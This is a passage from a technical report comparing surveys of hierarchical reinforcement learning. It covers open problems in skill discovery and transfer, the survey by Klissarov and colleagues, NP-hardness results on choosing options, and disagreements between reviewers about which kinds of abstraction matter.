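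### Open problems between 2020 and 2022

Eppe and colleagues compared artificial agents with animals. A New Caledonian crow can solve an unfamiliar puzzle by using a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then using the stone to release food. Eppe and colleagues knew of no artificial system that could solve such problems in a continuous environment. Agents could solve new tasks without practice only if the tasks were minor variations on old ones or took place in simple worlds such as grids.

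They distinguish *near transfer*, between similar situations, from *far transfer*, which depends on an abstract analogy. For example, picking up an object, moving the arm and letting go has the same structure as cutting a file from one folder, opening another and pasting it there. Of the four tests of transfer described earlier, new goals and new layouts are mostly near transfer, while a new domain requires far transfer.

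They thought the gap existed because most hierarchical agents had no world model and few learned coarser descriptions of the state. A third ingredient was curiosity, which leads animals to seek out informative experiences. Each of these mechanisms already existed in some system, but researchers had not combined them properly.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (Pateria and colleagues, 2021) covers four challenges: learning hierarchical policies, discovering subtasks, transfer, and multi-agent learning. It also suggests task domains for evaluating hierarchical methods. It cites work by Fox, Riemer and Levy on hierarchies with more than two levels.

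*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning: A Survey and Open Research Challenges* (Hutsebaut-Buysse et al., 2022) concentrates on what deep learning had added since the early work. It reviews hand-designed approaches, options, goal-conditioned policies and benchmarks. The survey considered automatic discovery an open question, because existing solutions relied heavily on expert knowledge, scaled poorly or needed too much experience. Agents had transferred what they learned within one problem setting, but transfer between very different problems was also an open question. Hierarchies usually saved experience overall only when an agent could reuse them on many very similar problems.

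Some of these problems have since moved:

| Open problem | Progress since | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a hierarchy automatically | Evans and Şimşek's method finds several levels of skills from a map, without a fixed number of levels | Large environments for which the agent has no map |
| Transfer | Cannon and Şimşek, and Yang and Maggioni, compared different depths on new layouts | New bodies and new domains |
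| Combining world models, coarser descriptions and curiosity | H-JEPA learns world models and separate descriptions at up to four levels | H-JEPA learns from recordings, so it does not use curiosity to gather experience |

Bagaria and colleagues' graph-building agent adds curiosity to a learned abstract model, but it has only one layer of skills. Researchers have therefore combined more of the listed mechanisms than they had in 2020, though these two systems still include different sets of them.

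Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues wrote that hierarchical methods typically still needed *on-policy* learning, which uses only fresh experience from the current policy. This was already debatable when they published it, because HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic had both learned from stored experience several years earlier. The statement may be true of the average method of the time, but not of the best-known attempts to train goal-setting levels together.

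### The survey by Klissarov and colleagues

The survey by Klissarov and colleagues, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, focuses on what each method is good for, mainly exploration, credit assignment or transfer. Earlier surveys grouped methods by technique or application. The survey covers 15 families of methods for discovering skills. Nine learn from the agent's own experience, two learn from recordings, and four use large pretrained models such as language models.

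A summary table marks which benefits each family provides and which it was explicitly designed to provide:

| Benefit | Families that provide it | Families designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 | 6 |
| Credit assignment | 11 | 3 |
| Transfer | 14 | 3 |

Transfer is therefore the most widely reported benefit but seldom the main aim. Two of the three families designed for transfer use language models, either to write reward functions or to act as the policy. The third is meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn related ones faster. The marks show what researchers have mainly studied but don't measure how large any benefit is.

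The table has no column for the number of levels, and the survey has no section on depth, only scattered remarks about deeper hierarchies. Klissarov and colleagues note that Evans and Şimşek's method learns several levels efficiently and that HEXQ produces several levels of skills. They list hierarchical option-critic among the extensions to option-critic. They present Hierarchical Actor-Critic as an improvement on HIRO because it doesn't need frequent rewards, but they describe it without mentioning its third level.

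The survey's formal definition leaves out options that call other options. This is for simplicity and isn't a judgement against deeper hierarchies, but it means readers can't use the survey to find out whether three-level methods generally do better than two-level ones.

The survey's central question is how an agent can discover useful structure for itself. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what good structure is. Most methods pursue a substitute goal, such as finding doorways or learning skills with clearly different effects. These goals are meant to help the agent learn, but that benefit is usually unproven, and skills that suit one task can seriously slow learning on another.

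A few researchers have instead tried to optimise the benefits directly, which is difficult even in small environments. Jinnai and colleagues proved that finding the set of at most $k$ options that lets an agent plan fastest is NP-hard, even when the environment has no randomness. This means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Choosing options that let a randomly moving agent visit every state soonest is also NP-hard, and so is choosing those that minimise the experience needed on future tasks.

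Approximate methods exist, and some have guarantees on how far the options they choose can fall short of the best set. Most need a complete map of the environment or enough data to build one. The results also cover only the choice of a single set of options. Choosing several layers at once is unlikely to be easier, because the usefulness of a higher-level skill depends on which lower-level skills the agent has.

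**When a hierarchy is worth learning.** Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to software libraries. A programmer with unlimited time and only one program to write might do best with assembly language, for its precise control over the machine. Libraries make the program slower to run but save work on every later program. Klissarov and colleagues likewise expect hierarchy to help most when tasks share parts that an agent can solve separately and recombine. An agent can make up for the work of discovering skills by solving many such tasks, as in the break-even calculation for the delivery robot, or reduce that work by starting from recordings or a pretrained model.

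Solway and colleagues' work gives this expectation some formal support. If an agent knows what range of tasks to expect, one hierarchy fits those tasks best in a precise sense. This hierarchy also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find the best policy for a task. The result depends on the agent's expectations being right.

Running a hierarchy also takes computation, since choosing a skill may require decisions at several levels. Longer-lasting skills spread this computation over more steps, but they can leave the agent committed to a bad choice when conditions change. Adding a third level, whose decisions normally last longest, could worsen both problems.

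Most of the survey's examples of transfer involve new goals or new layouts. Skills for reaching doorways remain useful when the goal moves, because they depend on how the rooms connect, not on where the reward is. Option-critic agents have adapted to new goals and starting positions. Pertsch and colleagues took skills learned from recordings and reused them in larger mazes. Skills that aim for particular states usually don't carry over to other parts of the environment, so the survey suggests rewarding changes in the state instead.

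One example of transfer is Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward functions for teaching skills to robots with a variety of bodies. It tests each candidate function with a full training run. The method of designing rewards carries over from one body to another, but the robots still have to learn the skills. The survey's discussions of transfer do not compare two-level hierarchies with three-level ones.

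Klissarov and colleagues point out that many methods for discovering skills from recorded data have been tested mainly on simulated robot navigation, usually without randomness. They call for tests on real-world tasks and camera images. Agents with different numbers of levels are also hard to compare because researchers have used different tasks or their own versions of the same grid. For example, the three-level agents of Levy, Riemer, and Evans and Şimşek have no common set of scores.

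**Language models.** The revised survey still describes language models as quite limited on long tasks when they choose low-level actions directly, citing work from 2024. This is out of date for programming, where current agents complete day-long tasks.

### Where the reviewers disagree

The reviewers agree that discovery is difficult, but they disagree about what is missing. Eppe and colleagues thought the field already had most of the tools and needed to combine them. Klissarov and colleagues see a more basic gap, because researchers don't yet know how to recognise a good hierarchy. If Eppe and colleagues are right, combining world models, coarse descriptions and curiosity should eventually produce far transfer without a new theory of what makes a hierarchy good. H-JEPA's gains from combining two of these are encouraging, but its tests involved only new goals in familiar environments.

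The surveys also differ on which kind of abstraction matters. Klissarov and colleagues define their subject as temporal structure and discuss state abstraction under related fields. Eppe and colleagues consider both temporal and state abstraction essential. Results on Konidaris's taxi problem and H-JEPA's ant maze mostly support Eppe and colleagues, since decisions that covered more time steps helped much more when the agent also had a coarser description of the state.

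Klissarov and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm makes a method hierarchical, whatever the structure of the finished agent, so a single network can qualify if its training involved skills or subgoals. Zhou and Kao's SAW qualifies because its policy learns from another policy that pursues nearby subgoals. This report instead counts levels in the finished agent, which makes SAW flat. SAW's success in comparisons with two-level agents is therefore evidence for hierarchy under Klissarov and colleagues' definition, but under this report's count it is evidence that a second level is unnecessary.
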